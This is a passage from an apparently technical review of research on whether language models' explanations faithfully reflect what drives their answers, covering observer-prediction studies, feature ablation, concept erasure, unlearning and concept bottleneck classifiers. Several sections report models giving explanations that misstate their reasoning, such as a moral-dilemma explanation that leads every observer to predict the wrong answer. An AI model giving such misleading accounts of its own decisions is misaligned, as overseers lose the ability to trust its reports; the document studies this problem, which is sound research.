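The models were not necessarily using some other rule that they failed to report. A model might label a new item by its resemblance to the examples, which would leave no short rule to state. The models also had to give a general rule, which is harder than giving a reason for one label. Asking them to reason first brought no consistent improvement, but all four date from 2024 and early 2025, and current reasoning models may do better.

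### What training changed

Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 threshold rules. They trained one version only to state the rule from the examples, and another to both state the rule and label items. They tested both versions on rules with combinations of attributes that had not appeared in training.

| Training | Direct labels correct | Stated rule equivalent to the hidden one |
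|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Rules and labels | 98% | 97% |

Results were similar for the other two forms of rule, which the model had not trained on. Language models can therefore avoid stating rules poorly, at least when the rules are this simple.

The middle row matters most for concept explanations because that model could state the right rule almost every time but still labelled items at chance. Training on both tasks made both the rules and the labels accurate, but the model still labelled items without writing the rule first, and nobody tested whether editing a stated rule would change the labels to match.

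### Predicting a nearby answer

Arbitrary rules are useful because the right answer is known, but people mostly want explanations of decisions in familiar domains. In those domains, an observer already has expectations about which labels the model will give, so it is essential to compare the observer's predictions with and without the explanation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes this comparison for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions come from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Each question describes a case in words and asks for one of two answers. Except in the moral dilemmas, the nearby question is another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. Using existing cases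 avoids the impossible ones that artificial edits can produce.

Five language models served as observers for 7,000 pairs of questions. Since an observer who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This removed about a third of their errors, a normalised gain of $9.55/27.5\approx35\%$. Across the 18 models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Very small models had the weakest results. Rewording the prompts and changing the set of observers made little difference.

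In one example where explanations helped, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her company. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time there, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer tenure. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation, and incorrectly when the researchers swapped the explanations.

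Even perfect explanations would not allow perfect prediction, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. The researchers estimated this limit by sampling answers repeatedly. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% reached using its explanations. Most of the shortfall from perfect prediction therefore has another cause.

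These results look much better than those for hidden rules, but the task is easier. An explanation only has to work for cases that differ in one or two features, and the observer can fill its gaps with common knowledge about hearts or jobs. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain fell as the researchers allowed the cases to differ more.

### Does the gain come from the observer?

An observer can predict many of a model's labels from its own knowledge. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the labels of text classifiers. They used equal numbers of cases that the classifier got right and wrong, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet observers who knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. To do so, they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's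 errors.

Explanations changed few of these predictions, and their quality sometimes made no difference. In one task, the observer predicted whether the classifier would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One method described the dentist class with terms such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Observers averaged 71.2% with either method's explanations.

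Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stops observers from answering directly, but the highest-scoring "explanation" in that setting just named the original class. Observers could learn from it what "Class_1" meant, but nothing about how the classifier decided.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is less affected by both problems. Its comparison subtracts what the observer can predict without the explanation. The observer also sees the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation can't increase the measured gain just by revealing that answer. If observers ignore some explanations, the measured gain will be too low.

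An explanation may correct an observer's tendency to predict too many changes without conveying much about the model. When the model's answer stayed the same from one case to the next, observers wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time without the explanation and 12–20% with it. But any text that makes the original answer look well supported might persuade an observer to expect the same answer again. The two most accurate observers were less prone to wrongly predicting a change, and gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

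To test whether any plausible explanation would work as well, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table gives the normalised gains for the three leading models in each family.

| Model family | With its own explanations | With another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
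| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations led to better predictions of its labels than explanations borrowed from other models, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the borrowed explanations achieved 88–95% of the gain, so most of it doesn't require information about a model that only that model could provide. The borrowed explanations may still be accurate, because two models that give the same answer often do so for the same reasons.

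The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to privileged access, meaning information about a model's own workings that an outsider lacks. A simpler possibility is that the advantage arises because the same weights produce both the explanation and the next answer. A model that tends to treat short tenure as important will do so in both, so its explanation would predict its next answer better than an outsider's would, even if the model had no access to how it reached the first answer.

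Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested for privileged access in another way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict itself and, from identical data, the other model. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Both models are small, and predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from explaining an answer, so this doesn't refute the advantage in the table, but it makes privileged access a less certain explanation for that advantage.

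Models can also be very poor at this kind of prediction before training. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own verdicts on moral disputes in which the user had stated an opinion, and asked whether the verdict would change without that opinion. Qwen3-8B always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered no, regardless of the correct answer.

### Explanations that mislead

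Explanations can improve prediction on average even when some of them make it worse. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. In the published comparison, 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen 3 model were highly misleading, compared with 5.8% to 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models.

In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, the model chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

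The share of misleading explanations could be too high, because the definition doesn't require the observers to have been right without the explanation, and some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway. It could also be too low, because an explanation that misled only four of the five observers doesn't count.

The moral dilemmas also had the lowest average gain, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so observers would have predicted better without its explanations. In the income task, by contrast, changes in race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common. *Walk the Talk?* found hidden social influences in ambiguous questions about people, so good results on routine predictions give little reassurance about sensitive ones.

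All of these observers were language models, and people may read explanations differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested human users, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes that study's results as positive.

### Why better prediction does not establish dependence

The observer tries to predict an answer that the model gives in a separate run, without the original explanation in its context, so that answer cannot depend on the explanation's words. The original answer might have depended on them, but the gain doesn't measure whether it did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* randomly varied whether the model wrote its answer or its explanation first, so some answers came before the explanation and could not have depended on it.

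An explanation can improve predictions of the model's labels just because the same tendency, such as giving great weight to short tenure, affects the explanation and both labels. The optimistic reading is therefore justified for people who want to predict a model's answers to similar cases, but not for those who want to correct a label by correcting a stated concept.

Even when a model follows its stated concepts exactly, the explanation may not help observers predict its labels if they would have expected those concepts anyway. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that changes a model's behaviour to fit the rules it states. This raised observers' accuracy when they weren't shown the rule from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the rule to add.

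## Experiments on the model's internal representations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look directly for the concepts that produce a label, then remove them and see whether the label changes. Experiments on inputs and outputs can't identify these internal concepts. The label may depend on a concept that the explanation omits, such as the friendly tone of a review, or may not depend on a concept that the explanation names.

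### Activations, directions and features

For each token a language model processes, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from the final state of that total. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers for each token, so an activation there can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

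Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that the further an activation lies along the direction for "has side effects", the more strongly the model represents side effects. Finding a direction usually takes labelled examples of a concept the researcher has chosen in advance.

A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a second network, which rewrites an activation $r$ as the strengths $a$ of a small number of active features and then rebuilds the activation from them:

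$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}r+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat r=W_{\text{dec}}a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training does not specify what a feature should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards from the texts that activate it.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from an activation while the model is running. Patching replaces the feature's strength with its strength from another run. In both cases, the researcher then runs the remaining layers and compares the answer's probability with its probability in the original run.

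### Do the reasoning and the direct answer share features?

Wang and colleagues asked whether a model's written reasoning activates the same features as answering the question directly. In the direct-answer pass, the model answers the question immediately. In the reasoning pass, it first writes its reasoning, and the researchers then run the model on the question and reasoning together. In each pass, they record the activation just before the model answers and convert it into features with the same autoencoder, so a given feature has the same direction in both.

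They measured the overlap in three ways:

- Cosine similarity compares the two full lists of feature strengths and equals 1 when they are proportional.
- Jaccard similarity is the number of features active in both passes divided by the number active in either. If each pass activates 100 features and 60 are the same, it is $60/140\approx0.43$.
- Recall takes the features active in the direct-answer pass and divides their total strength in the reasoning pass by their total strength in the direct-answer pass.

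Overlap doesn't show that the shared features matter to the answer, so the researchers also ablated them. If $m$ is 1 for each shared feature and 0 for the rest, then

$$r'=r-W_{\text{dec}}(a\odot m),\qquad \Delta p=p(\hat y\mid r)-p(\hat y\mid r').$$

Here $r$ and $a$ come from the direct-answer pass, $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and $\hat y$ is the model's answer. A $\Delta p$ of 0.6 means that removing the shared features lowers the answer's probability by 60 percentage points.

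The experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, two Gemma-2 models (2B and 9B) and two Qwen3 models (1.7B and 8B). The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), LogiQA (logic) and two sets of science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy.

Overlap was generally high. For Llama on LogiQA, cosine similarity was 0.91, recall 0.86 and Jaccard similarity 0.61. But overlap poorly predicted the causal effect, $\Delta p$. Among questions with above-median cosine similarity, 54% also had an above-median $\Delta p$, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Researchers who measured only overlap would therefore learn little about which features support the answer.

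### Is the effect specific to the shared features?

Removing any large part of an activation can damage a model's answer, so a fall in probability is hard to interpret without controls. Wang and colleagues also ablated random features that were active only in the direct-answer pass. For a norm-matched control, they added such features until removing them would move the activation about as far as removing the shared features did. They also ablated the strongest features in the direct-answer pass, using the same number as there were shared features. The table gives the average fall in the answer's probability on ARC-Easy.

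| Model | Shared features | Random others | Norm-matched others | Strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

Wang and colleagues describe the effects of the random controls as close to zero, which is accurate for the Gemma models but not for Llama, where random features had more than half the effect of the shared ones. Llama also had too few other features for an equal comparison, with an average of 13.5 shared features and only 5.2 active in the direct-answer pass alone. Removing those five or so features caused a drop of 0.20, and removing the thirteen or fourteen shared ones caused a drop of 0.37, so by this rough count the shared features were no more important per feature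 than the others. In the other four models, the gap is too wide for the number of features to explain.

The strongest features had almost the same effect as the shared ones, perhaps because the two sets mostly overlap. If so, knowing that a feature also appears in the reasoning pass may add little to knowing how active it is.

Some shared features were also unrelated to the particular question. When Wang and colleagues left in place the features shared on more than 90% of questions, the effect on LogiQA fell from 0.20 to 0.06 in Llama and from 0.41 to 0.20 in Gemma-2-9B. Most of Llama's effect on LogiQA therefore came from features that appear on almost any question of this kind. Leaving these features in place made no difference for either Qwen model.

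Another concern is that the shared features might just encode the answer letter. The researchers identified the features that each letter activates when the model reads it alone, and found that leaving these out of the intervention preserved 99.7% of the effect on average. But the features that respond to reading "B" may differ from those that lead the model to write "B", which should be active in both passes whenever the model is about to give that answer in both.

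The model was always about to give the same answer, because the analysis includes only questions on which the two passes agree. Wang and colleagues restricted it this way so that gains in accuracy from reasoning would not distort the comparison. The restriction also excludes the cases where reasoning changed the answer, which are the ones where the answer most clearly depends on what the model wrote.

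This limits what a high $\Delta p$ can show about dependence on the explanation. Suppose a model computes an answer immediately and then writes an argument for it. The features behind the answer would probably be active in both passes, and removing them would hurt the answer, so the model would score well even though its argument had no effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues define their measure as the reuse of causally important features across the two passes, and don't claim that it determines whether an explanation is faithful.

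The result also depends on the layer. For Llama, $\Delta p$ differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, while for the Qwen models it stayed fairly steady. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting either the peak or the average across layers. The average seems safer, because the peak can make a model look well grounded when only one layer has a high value.

### Features that the explanation leaves out

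Wang and colleagues used an automated system to describe in words what the shared features represent. One LogiQA question asks what follows from a passage about the decline of Chinese folk art. Gemma-2-9B correctly answered that folk culture needs rescue and protection, and its written reasoning discussed the crisis facing folk art. Some strongly active shared features matched this reasoning. Others responded to Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, or to exam-style text translated from Chinese. In the cases they examined, the written reasoning left out some features with a large causal effect and included some content that matched none of the most active features.

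These omissions don't by themselves make the reasoning unfaithful, because a feature may help the model process a passage without being a reason for the answer. A written concept such as "Effective: yes" has a definition in the prompt and a value that someone can check against the review, while a feature has a strength and an approximate description that an automated system produced afterward. Few readers would want an explanation to mention "contains transliterated names", but they would want it to mention a feature for an applicant's age. Somebody still has to judge which unmentioned features a good explanation should have included.

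### Erasing the concepts an explanation names

Researchers can also start from the concepts in the explanation, rather than searching for features and then describing them. *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) proposes NeuroFaith, a framework that compares an explanation with the activations behind the answer. The model answers first and explains afterwards, so the comparison tests only whether the explanation reports what caused the answer.

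For classification, a separate language model picks out the concepts that the explanation cites from a fixed list. The researchers find a direction $v$ for each concept by subtracting the average activation of texts without it from the average of texts with it:

$$v=\frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x\in X^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x\in X^-}h(x).$$

Replacing the activation $h$ with $h-\lambda v$ and increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gradually erases the concept. A straight line fitted to the label's probability as $\lambda$ increases gives the concept's effect, which counts as zero if it isn't statistically significant. If erasing "business" makes the label "business news" much less likely, an explanation that cites business gets credit for it. The results for all the cited concepts are combined into a score from 0 to 100%.

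Bhan and colleagues tested four models on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and Ledgar, a set of legal provisions. The table gives the average score of the explanations when the model's label was right and when it was wrong.

| Model | News, label right | News, label wrong | Legal, label right | Legal, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
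| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations of correct labels scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, though the differences on news were small. Larger models did not consistently score higher. Among the Gemma models, the score rose from 54.6% to 96.0% and then fell to 74.0%. These changes may partly reflect how well the directions capture the concepts in each model, since a poor direction can make a concept that matters look irrelevant.

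NeuroFaith tests only the concepts that an explanation names, so an explanation can score high even if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. The experiment included only texts whose concepts a simple classifier could detect in the model's activations.

A direction can also be misleading when concepts tend to occur together. Suppose an activation has just two coordinates, one for side effects and one for friendly tone. Reviews that mention side effects average $(1,-0.6)$ and the others average $(0,0.2)$, so the difference is $v=(1,-0.8)$. Subtracting $v$ from the activation of a review that mentions side effects removes the side effects but also adds 0.8 to the friendliness. If the model responds only to tone, the probability of "positive" will rise, and side effects will wrongly appear to affect the label. Balancing the two groups for tone would remove this error, but researchers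 can only balance the concepts they have thought of.

### Decoding a missing step

NeuroFaith treats two-step questions differently, because the right intermediate step is known. In one example, a model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film *Persona*. Bhan and colleagues check whether the model's activations represent Bergman, who links the film to the country. They replace a placeholder word in a new prompt with an activation and have the model describe it, without erasing anything.

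Even when the final answer was right, the correct link appeared in the decoded activations only 48–65% of the time. The models may sometimes have associated the film directly with the country, in which case an explanation that cites Bergman would be factually correct but would misdescribe how the model answered. The decoding may also have missed some links. In other cases, the activations contained the correct link but the explanation did not, though this happened less often in larger models.

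Bhan and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to recognise unfaithful explanations from the activations at the end of each explanation. For the classification tasks, they used only explanations with scores of exactly 0 or 100%. The F1 scores ranged from 61.1% to 74.5%, which they generously call reliable detection. If half of the explanations were faithful, always guessing "faithful" would give an F1 of 67% for that class, so the figures mean little without the class balance and averaging method.

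The classifiers also work by finding directions, which Bhan and colleagues use in another experiment to steer models towards more faithful explanations. In Gemma-2-27B, the directions for news and legal texts were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.49. But the largest similarity between the directions for two-step questions and legal texts was −0.37, so they partly opposed each other. This is evidence against a single internal signal of faithfulness that works across tasks.

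### Patching features into a direct answer

Ablation tests whether an answer needs certain features, while patching tests whether adding them is enough to change it. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) ran two small and now old models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on GSM8K maths problems. They used two kinds of prompt, one with only the problem and one with three worked solutions before it. They trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, copied feature strengths from the run with worked solutions into the run without them, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

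In the larger model, patching consistently raised the log-probability of the correct answer. In one configuration, replacing two features raised it by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller model, patching had erratic effects and often made the correct answer less likely. The researchers conclude that reasoning prompts produce causally useful features only in a sufficiently large model.

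Chen and colleagues' own control makes this conclusion doubtful. In the larger model, features chosen at random often worked better than the ones that differed most between the two runs. They suggest that useful information is spread across many moderately active features. But an autoencoder leaves most features inactive on any one input, so a random sample from its full dictionary should usually change very little.

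A likelier explanation is that the procedure rebuilds the whole activation from its features before passing it on. The rebuilt activation always differs slightly from the original, so the answer's probability can change even if no useful feature moves. Running the model on the rebuilt activation without swapping any features would show how much of the gain comes from this difference. Wang and colleagues' ablation avoids the problem by subtracting only the chosen features from the original activation. They also point out that features from two separately trained autoencoders are not directly comparable.

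The experiment has little bearing on written explanations because the activations came from the last token of the input. The patched features therefore reflect the worked solutions in the prompt, not reasoning the model wrote itself.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while it runs. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that deleting a step from the written text leaves this knowledge intact, so the model can reconstruct the step and give the same answer. They therefore remove the step from the weights:

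1. The model writes its reasoning, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. They train a copy of the model to make one of the sentences less likely, changing only weights in a part of each layer that earlier work identified as storing facts.
3. They ask the copy the original question and have it answer without writing any reasoning.
4. They repeat this with a fresh copy for every sentence.

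If any of the copies gives a different answer, the reasoning counts as faithful. A graded score measures how much the probability of the original answer falls.

Tutek and colleagues tested this unlearning method on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, with up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. Unlearning often changed the answer. When the changed models wrote new reasoning, it supported different answers, which suggests that unlearning affected more than the wording of one sentence. Human judges did not find the reasoning steps that mattered most in this test plausible as explanations.

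To check for wider damage, the researchers counted how many answers stayed the same on 20 other questions from the same dataset. The averages ranged from about 95% to 99%, and scores on a general knowledge test barely moved. But small amounts of damage add up when one change among several is enough to pass. If unlearning disturbs an unrelated answer 3% of the time and the reasoning has five sentences, then

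$$1-0.97^5\approx 0.14,$$

so about 14% of explanations could pass by accident. This assumes that the disturbances are independent and that the original question is no more fragile than the others.

Tutek and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided that the changed answers come from successful unlearning. The score could miss a faithful explanation if the model has several sufficient reasons for its answer, or if the unlearning fails to remove the knowledge. The unlearned sentence often remained fairly likely. For Llama-3-8B on sports questions, its probability fell by only 21% on average. The researchers didn't aim for complete removal, because that would probably have made the model's writing less fluent.

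The test also works only where the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* notes. It suits general knowledge much better than concepts found in an input. For example, the fact that this patient found her drug effective is in the review, not in the model's weights, so there is nothing to unlearn. One could try to unlearn a general rule instead, such as "effective drugs get positive reviews", but that would affect how the model handles every review.

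Tutek and colleagues call experiments that edit the written text "inherently flawed" as tests of faithfulness. This criticism is fair if the aim is to find out what a model knows, but not if the aim is to find out whether the label depends on the written concepts.

The internal methods don't agree closely with one another either. Wang and colleagues applied the unlearning test to Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, where unlearning a step changed the answer 22% of the time on average. The results had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with $\Delta p$, which in turn correlated at about 0.10 with tests that edit the reasoning text. They expected the low correlations because the tests measure different things.

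### Reading the answer before the explanation

If a model's label, such as "positive", is determined before the model writes its first concept, the concepts may not influence it. Researchers can check for this by recording the activation at the end of the prompt and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's eventual label from that activation.

An accurate probe would not show that the model had already decided, because the review largely determines the label and a probe could succeed by detecting that the patient sounds satisfied. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show the same problem in a related kind of experiment. Earlier researchers had derived labels from a model's activations and taken the model's success at predicting those labels as evidence that it could observe its own internal states. Singh and colleagues trained probes on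 the representations of the input words before any layer had processed them, and these probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

In one case, the labels described whether a model's stored knowledge or a false statement in the prompt had more influence on its activations. Probes that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50–57% of the time, compared with 42–54% for the models. A probe for the label of a drug review needs the same control. If the raw words predict the label equally well, a successful probe on later activations is not evidence that the model decided early. The control would also help with NeuroFaith's classifiers, which may recognise unfaithful explanations by their wording.

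Another check is to run the model repeatedly on the same prompt. The activation at the end of the prompt is the same in every run, so if the model labels a review "positive" in 60 runs and "negative" in 40, that activation cannot determine which label a given run produces.

Even if the model leans towards a label before it writes anything, the concepts it writes might still change that label. Researchers can test this by pushing the early activation towards "negative" while keeping the concept lines fixed, and separately by editing the concept lines while leaving the early activation alone. If the label follows the activation and not the edited concepts, it was largely determined before the model wrote the concepts. If the label follows the edited concepts, the early leaning was provisional.

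Whether a model can read its own activations is a separate question that matters for explanations given after the label. Singh and colleagues revisited experiments in which researchers add a concept's direction to a model's activations, then ask the model whether anything has interfered with them. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept. Four models with public weights often reported interference in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. The models apparently detected something unusual but couldn't tell whether it came from their activations or from the text. These results give little reason to assume that a model's explanation of its label comes from observing how it reached that label, though they don't rule out accurate reports about ordinary decisions.

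## Comparisons with systems that pass the label through the concepts

Some researchers have tried to make the label depend on the concepts by computing it in a separate step. Whether the label can still bypass the concepts depends on what that step receives.

*CBVLM*, the two-call system for medical images, gives its model the image as well as the concepts. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the concepts in words but not the image. Sun and colleagues compute the label with a linear layer over concept neurons. De Santis and colleagues' linearly interpretable concept embedding model (LICEM) uses a linear equation whose weights vary from text to text.

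| System | What the label step receives | Possible route around the concept values |
|---|---|---|
| *CBVLM* | Concept words, the image, up to four solved examples | The image |
| Chat-CBM | Concept words, solved examples, class descriptions, a shortlist of classes | The shortlist |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | The activations of the concept neurons | Anything else the activations encode |
| LICEM | Concept values, and weights computed from the text | The weights |

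### Concepts added to a prompt that keeps the image

*CBVLM* keeps the image in the diagnostic prompt, so the model can still take the label directly from the image. The paper states that adding the concepts to the prompt "ensures that the diagnosis is grounded on the identified clinical concepts", but adding them only makes this grounding possible.

The results on Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images, give some reason to suspect that the diagnosis didn't depend only on the concepts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 70.2% for the concepts and 85.4% for the diagnosis. An ordinary concept bottleneck model did better on the concepts (75.7%) but much worse on the diagnosis (74.0%). The image or the solved examples probably supplied information that the concepts lacked. But the language model might instead have combined the concepts better, so this comparison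 can't replace an experiment that changes the concepts.

Diagnosis improved when the prompt included the concepts, which is some evidence that they affect the label. But the prompt also describes each concept, and a description of what a melanoma looks like could help even if the model doesn't use the concepts found by the first call. The main experiments don't test whether reversing a concept changes the diagnosis. In Somov and colleagues' work, the models' answers often didn't change to match edited checklists when the evidence was still in the prompt, so correcting a concept may not change the diagnosis here either.

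### Concept words without the image

Chat-CBM prevents the language model from basing its label directly on the image. An image model scores each concept, and a program turns every score above 0.5 into words such as "wing color: black". The language model, which has no extra training for the task, then chooses a label from those words without receiving the image.

Besides the concepts, the prompt contains solved examples, a description of each candidate class and a shortlist of candidates. For one model, adding the descriptions raised accuracy on bird species from 73.8% to 80.1% with the same concepts. The descriptions act as the rule that connects concepts to labels, so a reader who sees only the concepts doesn't have the whole explanation.

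The shortlist could leak information that the concept words don't contain, because an ordinary linear classifier produces it from the numerical concept scores. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the classifier narrows the choice to two, so most of the narrowing happens before the language model reads any concept. The right species was one of the two for 82.5% of images, and the best language model chose it for 81.5%. On PBC, a blood-cell dataset, the prompt lists all five cell types, so the list contains no information about the answer.

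He et al. tested how label accuracy changes when they replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones. The table gives this accuracy in percent. A hard bottleneck rounds every concept score to 0 or 1 before computing the label. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score.

| System | Birds: no correction | Birds: a tenth corrected | Birds: all corrected | Blood cells: no correction | Blood cells: all corrected |
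|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 75.3 | 78.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| Hard bottleneck | 70.8 | 73.8 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 98.8 |
| Concept embedding model | 79.9 | 82.6 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Chat-CBM | 79.8 | 88.9 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 99.9 |

Chat-CBM gained the most from the first few corrections on birds. Part of the gain comes from the shortlist, which the researchers recomputed after each correction. In one published case, the image model wrongly labeled a bird's eyes and bill as black, and the language model answered "rhinoceros auklet". When a user wrote that the eyes were white and the bill orange-red, the language model changed its answer to "crested auklet", the correct answer. The language model doesn't see the image, so it can't use it to reject such a correction.

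The near-perfect accuracy after full correction is less impressive than it looks. In AwA2, a third dataset, where the language model reached 99.96%, the concept labels are assigned to animal classes and not to individual pictures. The fully corrected concepts for a picture of an antelope are therefore the same list that the prompt gives as the description of antelopes, so the model only has to find the match.

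Six further datasets have no concept labels, so He and colleagues had a second language model choose which concepts to emphasise, remove or add. Five such edits raised accuracy on textures from 73.4% to 97.7%. However, the second model's prompt included the correct class, which a user who needed the system would not know. The gain therefore measures how far the label responds to changes in the concepts, not how much the system would help an uncertain user.

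The concepts for these datasets can also contain the label. For the globe thistle, the list of typical concepts includes "thistle-like flower" and "also known as the blue thistle". A classifier that works only from such concepts depends on them completely, but its explanation is circular because the concepts already state the label.

Chat-CBM also writes an analysis before its answer, and that analysis may misstate what the answer depended on. The answer must come from what is in the prompt, but the analysis may single out a bird's bill when its eye colour made the difference.

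### A linear layer over concept neurons

In Sun and colleagues' classifier, the label comes from a fixed weighted sum of concept activations, so removing a concept removes its contribution to the label. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, deleting the neuron for "overpriced" changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of those reviews, or 79%, clearly complained about the price.

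That leaves 564 reviews in which the neuron changed the label although the judge did not clearly find the concept. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes. Another likely cause is the way the researchers produced the training targets for the neurons:

1. They had ChatGPT list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, scored how closely each review matched each concept.
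3. They set the score to zero whenever the concept came from a class other than the review's true class.

The last step, called automatic concept correction, uses the label to decide whether the concept is present. If a happy customer writes that the meal was expensive but worth it, this step sets the target for "overpriced" to zero. The neuron therefore learns something like "complains about the price in a review that is negative overall".

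This step raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of a black-box model with no concept layer. It added 1 to 4.4 points on the three other datasets. For news topics the correction seems harmless, because a concept such as "mentions a league table" rarely fits a business story. For reviews, some of the gain probably comes from label information that the concept names don't describe.

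The neurons don't simply copy the label, though. In the published example, a reviewer praised the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the classifier labelled the review negative. Once "overpriced" was removed, "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" produced a positive label. Both concepts come from the positive class, so a neuron that had learned its corrected targets perfectly would have been inactive for this review.

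Human raters would probably not notice the problem. Sun and colleagues asked raters whether the texts that most strongly activated each neuron matched its concept, and the average rating was 4.12 out of 5. For "overpriced", those texts would be angry complaints about price, which match the name, so raters would not see the mild complaint in a glowing review.

### A linear equation rewritten for every text

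A linear layer with fixed weights gives the same label to any two reviews with the same concept values. The drowsiness review needs something more flexible, because the reviewer excuses the side effect. LICEM computes the score of class $i$ as

$$\hat y_i=\sigma\Big(\sum_j \hat w_{ij}\hat c_j+\hat b_i\Big),$$

where $\hat c_j$ is the value of concept $j$ and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The weights $\hat w_{ij}$ and the bias $\hat b_i$, a starting score that doesn't depend on any concept value, both come from small networks. These networks take concept embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers that another network computes from the text.

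In this example, the class is "positive", the bias is zero and both concepts are present, so $\hat c=1$ for each. With invented weights of 2.0 for effectiveness and −0.3 for side effects, the total is 1.7 and the probability of "positive" is 0.85. A second patient's drug also worked, but the side effects were unbearable. The concept values are the same, but the weights might be 0.8 and −1.8, which gives a total of −1.0 and a probability of 0.27.

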